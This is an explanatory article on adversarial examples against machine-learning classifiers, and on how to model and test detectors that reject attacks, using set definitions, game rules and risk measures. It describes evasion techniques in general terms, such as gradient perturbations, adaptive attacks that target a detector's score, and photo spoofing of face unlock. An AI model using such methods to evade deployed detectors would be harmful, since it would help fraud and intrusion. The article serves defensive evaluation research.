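# Detectors as limits on what an attacker can submit: modelling and testing detection defences against adversarial examples

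## What a detector does to an attacker's choices

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for photographs, or "spam" or "not spam" for emails. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. They work well on ordinary inputs but badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err.

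Some defences add a detector that accepts or rejects each input to the classifier. If the detector accepts, the system uses the classifier's answer. If it rejects, the system gives no answer, raises an alarm or passes the input to a person. An attacker therefore needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. How much harder this is than fooling the classifier alone depends a good deal on how the attacker searches for such an input.

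### Adversarial examples

Attacks of this kind are older than today's neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts 2004 work on spam filters among the early cases, and credits two research groups with independently finding an effective way to attack neural networks in 2013. The attacker computes whether each pixel of an image should be slightly lighter or slightly darker to push the network towards a mistake, then shifts the pixels accordingly. Later versions repeat this step many times. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, trained a standard image classifier that labelled 95.36% of unaltered test images correctly. After ten such steps on each image, it labelled only 0.22% correctly.

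The term "adversarial example" is used in different ways. NIST uses it for a modified copy of an ordinary input that stays close to the original. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a wider definition based on the attacker's intention, so the input need not start as a normal one or fool the model. This definition lets us measure what share of adversarial examples fool a model, which would always be 100% if the definition required success. Some attackers succeed if the model gives any wrong label, but an intruder at a door with face recognition must be identified as someone with access.

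### How far the attacker may move an input

In most experiments, the attacker starts with a normal input x, whose correct label y the researchers know, and may alter it only slightly. The limit is mainly there to keep y correct. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the researchers can score the classifier's answer without asking a person to label the new image. Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game for basic research and recommends allowing the largest change that keeps the true class the same.

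The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and what it allows depends on how change is measured. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, each with brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker changes it to (103, 96, 100, 100). The differences are 3, −4, 0 and 0. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, ignoring sign, which is 4. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. If the attacker instead raises all four pixels by 4, the ℓ∞ distance is still 4, but the ℓ2 distance is 8. Both changes are therefore within an ℓ∞ budget of 4, but only the first is within an ℓ2 budget of 5.

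The choice of distance metric can matter a lot. Goodfellow compares distances between handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Excluding 1s, the closest two digits of different classes in ℓ2 distance are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 leaves it perfectly readable but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 4.8. An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9, and a classifier that labelled the result "9" would be correct. The ℓ∞ distance is smaller for the noise (0.3) than for the change of digit (1.0), as it should be.

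Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with each photograph made of 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 from the standard public leaderboard. They are 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance and 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. An attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single number by 0.5, half its range, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

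### The undetected set

The attacker's action space, A(x), is the set of inputs that the attacker is able and willing to submit when starting from x. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, A(x) contains every image within ℓ∞ distance ε of x. Real attackers often have different options, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats a realistic statement of those options as a basic part of any security analysis. The definitions below work for any A(x).

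With no detector in place, the attacker succeeds with any allowed input that the classifier f mislabels. Call the set of these M(x):

M(x) = {x′ ∈ A(x) : f(x′) ≠ y}

In words, M(x) holds every x′ in A(x) for which the classifier's answer differs from the correct label y.

A detector usually computes a score g(x′), which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold τ. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small network to output a score between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the input is adversarial. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, get their score from a second classifier. If the main classifier answers "truck" and the second gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the second gives it only 0.2, the score is 0.8, and a detector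 with a threshold of 0.6 would reject the input. Some researchers, including Pang and colleagues, instead compute a measure of certainty and reject inputs that fall below the threshold. Flipping the signs of the score and the threshold converts one convention into the other.

The undetected set is the part of the action space that the detector accepts:

U(x) = {x′ ∈ A(x) : g(x′) ≤ τ}

The attacker's problem is then to find an input that belongs to both M(x) and U(x). *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes this as fooling the classifier and the detector simultaneously. Adding a detector doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, so M(x) stays the same, but it limits which members of M(x) the attacker can use. An attack on x is possible only if M(x) and U(x) share at least one member, and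 the attacker still has to find one. Lowering τ shrinks U(x) but also makes the detector reject more normal inputs from honest users.

### One hundred inputs

Suppose that for some image x the attacker has 100 allowed inputs, and the classifier mislabels 20 of them. The detector flags 19 of those 20 and, for simplicity, accepts all 80 that the classifier labels correctly. The undetected set then has 81 members, only one of which is useful to the attacker.

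If 20 inputs fool a classifier and the detector catches 19 of them, an attacker who knows the 20 inputs but not about the detector, and submits one at random, is caught 95% of the time. An attacker who also knows about the detector can look for the one input it misses. Once this attacker finds and submits that input, the detector never catches the attack, even though the classifier, detector and threshold are unchanged.

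The 95% is an average detection rate, which depends on how the attacker chooses inputs as well as on the detector. If the attacker's method chose the one unflagged input half the time, the same detector's rate would be 50%. Worst-case detection requires the detector to flag every member of M(x), which it fails to do for this image. Improving a detector so that it flags 19 of the 20 inputs instead of 10 raises the average from 50% to 95% but doesn't change the worst case. Flagging the twentieth adds only five more points to the average, but the attacker then has no undetected input left in M(x).

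Detectors with the same average detection rate can also protect very different numbers of images. Suppose each of 1,000 images has 20 allowed inputs that fool the classifier. One detector misses a single input for every image. Another flags all 20 for 950 of the images and none for the other 50. Both detect 95% of the inputs on average, but against an attacker who searches well, the first protects no images and the second protects 950. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a robust detector using robust risk with detection, which counts an image as a failure if even one allowed input fools the classifier and goes undetected.

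Real action spaces contain far more than 100 actions. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to eight steps in either direction. That gives 17 options per number, including no change, and roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images in all. A detector that rejected all but one in a trillion of these would still accept about 10³⁷⁶⁸. Most of those may be harmless, but there are too many to check one by one, so a person testing a detector has to search for the harmful ones much as an attacker would.

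Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran such a search on CIFAR-10 against four standard detectors, with thresholds meant to reject about 5% of normal images. When they aimed the attack at each detector's own score, the detectors accepted 98% to 100% of the inputs that fooled the classifier. Their own detector, trained on such attacks, accepted 57%. For the remaining 43%, the search ended on an input that the detector flagged, but a better search might have found one it accepted. Gilmer and colleagues make the general point that measured robustness can be too high when the attack only approximates the worst case.

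### What the attacker knows

In the 100-input case, the attacker who ignored the detector is oblivious, and the one who looked for the gap is adaptive. Metzen and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2017 when they tested detectors against "static" adversaries, who can access only the classifier, and "dynamic" ones, who can also use the detector.

Gilmer and colleagues explain high detection rates against oblivious attackers by who moves first. An attack that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train a detector to recognise the pattern. When the attacker's choices depend on the defender's model, there is no fixed pattern to learn, because a new detector leads the attacker to choose different inputs.

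How well an adaptive attacker can exploit a detector depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model and the detector, and in the 100-input case can compute g for each of the 20 candidates to see which one scores below τ. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the responses. If this attacker already knows which 20 inputs fool the classifier but can only query the detector, they have to try the inputs in turn. They have a k/20 chance of finding the one that passes within k tries, and need 10.5 tries on average. An attacker who knows nothing about either program has 100 candidates and needs 50.5 tries on average. If the system locks the account at the first rejection, the attacker with 20 candidates has a 5% chance of success, so a limit on repeated queries can matter as much as the detector's accuracy.

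Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, consider an attacker between these extremes, who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but does not have the trained detector itself. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and finds inputs that get past it. Those inputs may also get past the real detector, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Terms for these attacks are used inconsistently. NIST treats adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, and Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for widely differing amounts of access. It is safer to describe how much access an attacker has separately from whether the attacker adapts to the detector, since an attacker can have complete knowledge of the classifier and still be unaware of the detector, or can adapt to a detector after seeing only its rejections.

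Metzen and colleagues point out that a system often has to show users its classifications but can keep the detector's output internal, so giving the attacker white-box access to the detector is a stronger assumption than giving access to the classifier alone. NIST's reason for white-box testing is that it measures the system against a worst-case adversary. A detector that holds up under that test does not depend on its design staying secret.

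### Why detection looked easier

Researchers turned to detection largely because they were having little success building classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly. Carlini and Wagner, who evaded ten proposed detectors in a 2017 study, wrote that no defence had yet achieved this. Classifiers have improved slowly since then. In 2021 Pang and colleagues reported that researchers struggled to get even the best models above 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under attack. In the leaderboard data that Bunzel analysed in 2026, the most robust model reached 75.28% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but it labelled only 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

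Detecting an altered image seemed easier than classifying it correctly, and Tramèr notes that researchers had largely assumed it was. A defender can reject an image after noticing only that something is wrong with it, but has to work out what the image shows to label it correctly. In the 100-input case, a robust classifier would have to label all 20 of the troublesome inputs correctly, while a detector can flag them without identifying what they show. Formally, a defence with a detector succeeds if it labels the normal image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version. A classifier that is always right already meets this condition without rejecting anything, so detection cannot be harder than correct classification.

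Rejecting an input can also be useful. Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where an alarm could switch off automatic control, call in a human and warn that somebody might be tampering with the input. This argument is weaker where nobody is available to take over, and it fails if the detector rejects so many normal inputs that the system stops being useful.

The detector built by Metzen and colleagues worked surprisingly well against attackers with no access to it. They had seen a reason for doubt, since adversarial changes are tiny, sometimes invisible to a person, and a detector might miss them too. But a change that flips the classifier's answer must alter the values computed inside the network, and the detector took those values as its input. An attacker with access to the detector can look for an input that flips the answer while keeping the detector's score low.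 To rule that out, the detector has to flag every input the attacker could use to flip the answer.

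## Listing what the attacker could do without a detector

Every input that a detector needs to flag comes from the attacker's action space, A(x), so anyone designing or testing a detector first needs to know what A(x) contains. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are one possible way to define it, suited to experiments on photographs. In a real system, A(x) depends on what the attacker wants, what they start from and who else will see the result.

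### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what requirements the submitted input must meet. The most restrictive is indistinguishable perturbation, in which the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that a person could not notice.

With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also works from a given input but can change it visibly, as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a program that looks for copies of the broadcast. Viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate cropping, a thick border or video filmed off a television, so the attacker has no reason to hide the changes from them.

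A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks genuine to a person. Suppose cameras at an entrance compare faces with a list of banned people. Guards, who don't know those faces, check that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. A banned group that needs to get only one member inside can send whoever is easiest to disguise, in any disguise that still looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The disguised face doesn't have to stay close to any particular photograph.

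A content-constrained input has to carry a payload but can otherwise take any form. A spammer needs the email to deliver an advertisement, but can misspell the words that filters look for or put the whole text in an image. A malware author needs a program that still does its damage, and a vast number of programs meet that requirement.

An unconstrained input can be anything. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold whatever they like in front of the camera, with nobody watching. A printed photo of the owner is often enough. *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* (Speight, 2026) reports that a photo fooled 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022 in laboratory tests by the UK consumer organisation Which?. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (TechCentral.ie,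 2026) gives a similar figure of 92 out of 133 phones from a consumer association's tests. Phones that map the depth of a face are much harder to fool. An experiment that allowed only small changes to a picture of the thief's own face would miss this attack.

The same classifier can face different action spaces depending on where it is deployed. If nobody guards the entrance, the banned group no longer needs to look natural, so their inputs also become unconstrained.

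### The small-perturbation rule

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used much the same rule, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. Of the five action spaces, indistinguishable perturbation is the closest to this rule. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to work this way and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, which helps them deny the attack or keep using it for longer, but if a subtle change fails, they can usually try an obvious one.

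Researchers have often motivated the rule with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A fallen sign fools the classifier from every angle and in any light, and knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Subtly altering a licence plate to fool traffic cameras has a similar problem. A person may review the picture, so a driver would do better with a spray or fake mud that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.

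A defence that does well under the rule can also fail badly outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which was designed for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and had withstood repeated attacks within that budget. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%, although every digit stayed readable. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. The model made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

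An attacker can even submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs make this easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's leaderboard data mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about 16 random images on average to find a mistake, compared with a few hundred for the best ordinary classifier.

The rule is well justified as a research test because researchers can score the altered images automatically. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks* suggests that the rule became popular because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of a particular application. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, writes in his own notes to it that small-change research is useful if it reveals something basic about neural networks, which might later help with security. He also argues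 that the number of mistakes a model makes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and small-change attacks find mistakes very reliably.

Both sides have a point, because failing the small-change test is more informative than passing it. If an attacker's real options include all the small changes, a detector that misses some harmful ones is unsafe whatever else it catches. A detector that catches every small change may still miss other attacks, such as a photo, a background pattern or a rewritten program. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions to the small-change problem did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

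### Four sources of limits

The attacker's goal, the format or physics of the input, the people who will see it, and the defender's detector all limit what the attacker can submit. The first three limits determine A(x), and a designer can write them down before choosing a detector.

| Case | The attacker's goal | Format or physics | People who see the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-view stream | The match stays watchable | A video the site can play | Viewers, who want the stream to work |
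| Guarded entrance | One member of the group gets in | A disguise that someone can make and wear | Guards looking for odd behaviour |
| Spam | The advertisement reaches a reader | A valid email | The recipient |
| Malware | The program does its damage | A file the computer can run | Usually nobody |
| Stolen phone | The phone unlocks | Something the camera can capture | Nobody |

Let G be the set of inputs that serve the attacker's goal, F the set that the format and physics allow, and H the set that would not lead an observer to stop the attack. The action space is the set of inputs that belong to all three:

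A(x) = G ∩ F ∩ H

The detector then narrows A(x) to the undetected set U(x).

The detector deserves separate treatment because the defender chooses its rule and the attacker can study that rule. Knowing how a detector computes its score helps an attacker get past it, whereas knowing how an internet protocol works doesn't let anyone send a message that the protocol makes impossible. Human observers are somewhere in between. A defender can hire and train guards but cannot set exactly what they notice, and an attacker has no formula for computing it.

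### Impossible inputs in network and phishing data

Photographs have few format limits, since a pixel can take any value regardless of its neighbours. A record of network traffic lists features such as the protocol, the service and the number of bytes sent, and some combinations of these can't occur. For example, only the TCP protocol uses the markers called TCP flags, so a record that combines them with UDP, another protocol, is impossible. An attack that changes each feature separately can easily produce such a record.

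Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often this happens. They used a network-intrusion data set from 1999 and a set of 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones. To find the format rules, they listed every possible rule of a certain form and deleted each one that any genuine record broke. One possible rule is "the protocol is TCP or the service is SSH", where SSH is a remote-login service that runs over TCP. A single genuine web-address lookup over UDP breaks this rule, so it would be deleted. This left 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data. They chose the form of rule that forbids the fewest inputs, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible.

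They then attacked classifiers for both data sets with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step attack described earlier. The gradient measures how the model's error would change if each feature rose or fell slightly. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of the resulting records broke a format rule. They also tried to repair these records by changing a few features. Some could not be repaired and others no longer fooled the classifier, which restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

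Results like these can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose an attack produces 100 records that fool a classifier, and 82 of them break the format rules, so a real attacker could never have sent them. A detector that checks only those rules catches 82% of the records, but its detection rate within A(x) is zero because the attacker can still send the other 18.

An attacker can also work around a format check. Sheatsley and colleagues built a second attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step and then repairs the record. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule before repair, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. After repair, almost all of its records complied.

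Correctly formatted traffic may still fail as an attack, so the researchers treated the attacker's goal as a separate limit. They kept each feature within the range seen in real attacks of the same type. For instance, if malicious floods always have high packet rates, an altered flood must have a high rate too. This substitutes for replaying the traffic to see whether the attack works, which is often impossible because the data sets don't include the original packets.

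Rules learned from data are only estimates of the real limits. When the team learned the rules from training records alone, 1.7% of new network records and 0.45% of new phishing records broke them. A system that discarded every record that broke a rule would reject these records too. The method also becomes slow as the number of features grows, and the team cut the network data from 41 features to 11 to make it practical.

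### Training on attacks that could not happen

Researchers often use unrealistic attacks because they are fast to run. In the malware experiments in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce an example by changing the numbers that describe a file. A realistic attack, which altered the file itself and ran it to check that it still worked, took 45 seconds. The team wanted to know whether the fast examples could replace the slow ones in hardening, which means training a model on attack examples so that it learns to classify them correctly.

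They tested this on text, traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and Windows malware. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.31% of the synonym attacks. The table shows the percentage of realistic attack examples that each model classified correctly.

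| Data | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.2 | 43.21 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Unrealistic examples worked perfectly for botnet traffic, helped somewhat with text and did almost nothing for malware, where using four times as many made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the realistic and unrealistic attacks changed the data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. For botnet traffic, the similarity between the two kinds of attack was between 0.88 and 0.97, and on the Neris data both relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity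 was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved examples much further than the unrealistic one.

Obeying the known format rules did not close this gap. Another malware attack produced feature values that satisfied every rule the researchers had written down, but it did not guarantee that a working file with those values existed. Hardening on this attack left accuracy at 75.75%, slightly lower than before.

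The high scores in the last column call for some caution, because most come from testing a model on the same attack it was trained on. An attacker who knew about the hardening might do better. The text results are more reassuring, because hardening on one synonym attack also helped against another. Detectors that learn from attack examples probably have the same problem, because one trained on impossible inputs may learn to recognise only those.

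### How real attackers behave

Most real attackers seem to use simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Their evidence included 100 phishing pages built to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

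*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view of network intrusion. It argues that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or freely query it, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. It also claims that nobody has documented a gradient-based intrusion, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds little new evidence about attackers. Successful attacks may also go undocumented because nobody notices them or the victim keeps quiet.

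Attackers who don't compute gradients can still adapt to a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This also searches A(x), though usually more slowly than a gradient-based attack. So even if no gradients are found in real attacks, that doesn't justify testing a detector only against attackers who ignore it.

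Simple attacks can also be very profitable. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe criminals who used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and took $77 million through false invoices. As a remedy, Raff et al. suggest changing the system around the classifier, for example by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys.

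### When robustness is worth the cost

Raff and colleagues argue more generally that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They compare an ordinary model that is correct on a share a of normal inputs with a robust model that is correct on a − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on normal inputs. The two error rates are then:

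ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − a) + p = 1 − a + pa

robust: 1 − a + z

If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is better only when z is less than pa. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be above 94.05%. This leaves out the cost of training the robust model, which can be 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary training.

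Current robust models lose more accuracy than that and still fail against many attacks. Going by Bunzel's data, attacks would have to make up about 7% of inputs before the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 made fewer mistakes than the best ordinary model. If a mistake on an attack did ten times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary input, that threshold would fall to about 0.8%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. They rated how likely each type of attack is using their own judgement, without measured attack rates.

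Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and advise other firms to include robustness in their long-term plans. As firms fix simpler weaknesses, fooling the model may become the easiest attack left. They also think attackers are unlikely to have full knowledge of a model in most settings, but this doesn't hold for software that customers install on their own computers. In one of their cases, people reverse-engineered the list that the antivirus product Cylance used to avoid false alarms, and found that adding text from it to malicious files made the product accept them. Anyone could get a copy of the product and study it, and Raff and colleagues judged a robust model to be one of the few workable defences.

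## Writing the detector into the rules of the game

The same detector in front of the same classifier can protect two companies very differently. One might keep the detector on its own servers and prosecute anyone it catches, while the other ships a copy to every customer and lets rejected users try again. Researchers capture such differences by describing the contest between attacker and defender as a game, with rules that specify who moves first, what the attacker knows, what counts as success and what each side loses when an input is rejected.

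### Who moves first

In the 100-input case, 20 inputs fool the classifier. Suppose the defender can flag only 19 of them, because flagging all 20 would cause too many false alarms. If the attacker announces an input before the defender chooses what to flag, the defender flags that input and the attack always fails. If the defender announces the 19 first, the attacker submits the one left unflagged and always succeeds. If both choose at random without seeing the other's choice, the attack succeeds one time in 20.

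By the same logic, Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender can train a detector on samples of any attack fixed in advance. But an attacker who moves second can choose inputs that look nothing like those samples.

A defender who moves second can still lose, because a fixed attack whose inputs closely resemble normal ones is hard to detect without many false alarms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies the case where neither side sees the other's move. It finds that the attacker should largely copy the statistics of normal behaviour but stick to the most rewarding actions.

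Most research on small perturbations has the defender move first, but Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on detectors often leave the order unclear. Carlini and Wagner didn't discuss whether the detectors they evaded in 2017 might still be useful against attackers who had already settled on a method.

### Reactive and proactive defence

Outside the laboratory, the attacker and the classifier's designer usually each move many times. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes a reactive cycle in which the attacker studies the current classifier and finds a way around it. The designer then collects examples of the new attack and retrains the classifier or adds new features. *Wild Patterns* (2017) illustrates the cycle with spam filters, which had to change each time spammers found a new way to disguise their text.

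In a proactive defence, the designer simulates likely attacks before releasing the system, adds countermeasures and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues expect this to slow, but not end, the reactive cycle, because attackers then need more time, skill and money to find each weakness.

Reactive defence can still be worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of malware detectors that target known malware families used by unsophisticated attackers, or that help analysts sort through files after a successful attack. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that, in certain abstract models, a defender who keeps learning from past attacks can compete with one who anticipates future attacks.

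Whether a reactive detector is adequate depends partly on how much harm an attack does before the defender responds. A spam filter that needs a thousand examples of a new trick lets through a thousand nuisance emails, but even a single intruder in a guarded building may do unacceptable harm. To judge a reactive detector, a tester therefore needs to know how quickly attackers change methods and how quickly the defender updates. A proactive detector has to withstand attackers who change methods immediately.

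### What the attacker knows about the detector

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, give the attacker a private version, D′, of the real detector, D. D′ may be an exact copy or a rough guess. The attacker tries candidate inputs against D′ until it accepts one, then submits that input to the real system. The attacker wins only if D also accepts the input and the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wanted.

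Even a flawed copy can help a lot. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidates that fool the classifier, and D would accept 50 of them. A candidate picked at random has a 5% chance of getting through. Now suppose D′ agrees with D on 90% of the candidates that D accepts and on 90% of those D flags. D′ then accepts 45 of the 50 candidates that D accepts and 95 of the 950 that D flags. If the attacker submits one of these 140 at random, the chance of getting through is 45/140, or 32%.

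Fenaux and Kerschbaum also grade how much an attacker knows about any further defences. The attacker may know a defence completely, its design but not its exact settings, or only a list of defences that the system might use. They gathered 83 mostly recent papers on image attacks and found that none of the attacks used any information about the defence. High detection rates against published attacks may therefore be poor evidence of how well a detector would work against an informed attacker.

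### What counts as success

With the defender moving first and the attacker fully informed, the defender's problem is to choose a classifier f and a detector g that leave the attacker's best response as weak as possible:

min over (f, g) of E[ max over x′ ∈ U(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{f(x′) ≠ y} equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x′ and 0 otherwise. The attacker searches the undetected set U(x) for an input that makes this term 1. E is the average over normal inputs x with correct labels y, so the expression is the share of normal inputs from which an attack can succeed. The defender can lower this share by improving f so that it makes fewer mistakes, or by changing g, which changes U(x).

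Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, train a classifier and a rejection rule together on a problem of this form. They note that an attacker who targets only the classifier is weaker than one who targets both. Searching for inputs that fool f, instead of searching over U(x), would model this weaker, oblivious attacker and make the defence look better than it is.

As written, the problem has a useless solution. A detector that rejects everything leaves U(x) empty, so no attack succeeds, but no honest user gets an answer either. Robust risk with detection, as Tramèr defines it, closes this loophole by counting a rejected clean input as an error:

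robust risk with detection = E[ 1 if g(x) > τ, or if f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ ∈ U(x); otherwise 0 ]

An unaltered input x that the system accepts and mislabels already counts as a failure, because x belongs to its own action space. The only new condition is g(x) > τ, which means the detector rejects x.

For example, suppose a detector rejects 50 of 1,000 unaltered images. It accepts another 30, but the classifier mislabels them. The attacker can alter 320 more so that the detector accepts them and the classifier mislabels them. The robust risk with detection is (50 + 30 + 320)/1,000, or 40%. A detector that rejected everything would have a robust risk of 100%.

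In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) measure the two kinds of failure separately. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system rejects or mislabels, and adversarial error is the share from which an attack can succeed. They minimise natural error + λ × adversarial error, where a larger λ gives more weight to attacks. This suits applications where one kind of failure is much worse than the other, but a high λ again favours the useless solution of rejecting everything, which always scores exactly 1. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has a natural error of 6.4% and an adversarial error of about 24.7%, so it scores worse than rejecting everything once λ exceeds about 3.8.

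### What a rejection costs the defender

Tramèr, like Laidlaw and Feizi, lets the system reject altered inputs without penalty. That makes sense if every altered input comes from an attacker whom the defender is happy to turn away, but somebody else may need the answer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, so a person has to step in.

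One alternative is to give every rejection a fixed penalty. In the two-class version that Kato and colleagues study, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, where c lies between 0 and 1/2. If c were 0, the system could reject everything without penalty. If c were 1/2 or more, rejecting would be no better than guessing at random between the two classes, which has an average penalty of 1/2.

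A positive c doesn't fully prevent mass rejection. Rejecting every input gives an average loss of c, which is lower than the loss from answering them all if the attacker can force mistakes on more than a share c of inputs. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) reports this kind of behaviour in experiments with simple linear classifiers. A higher penalty for rejection generally led to fewer rejections and more errors, but classifiers trained against the largest perturbations rejected almost every input.

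Chen and colleagues instead make the penalty for rejecting an input depend on r, the distance between the altered input and the original. They argue that a system should be able to label a barely changed image, so rejecting one should carry a high penalty, whereas rejection may be the best response to a large change. Their step rule sets the penalty to 1 up to some fraction of the budget ε and to 0 beyond it. Their ramp rule sets it to (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 to 0 as r grows from 0 to ε, and falls faster for larger t. The table shows the penalty for a rejection under each rule when ε is 8/255 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

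| Rule | Unaltered image | Changed by 2/255 | Changed by 6/255 | Changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rejection of altered images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed cost, c = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Step, up to half the budget | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

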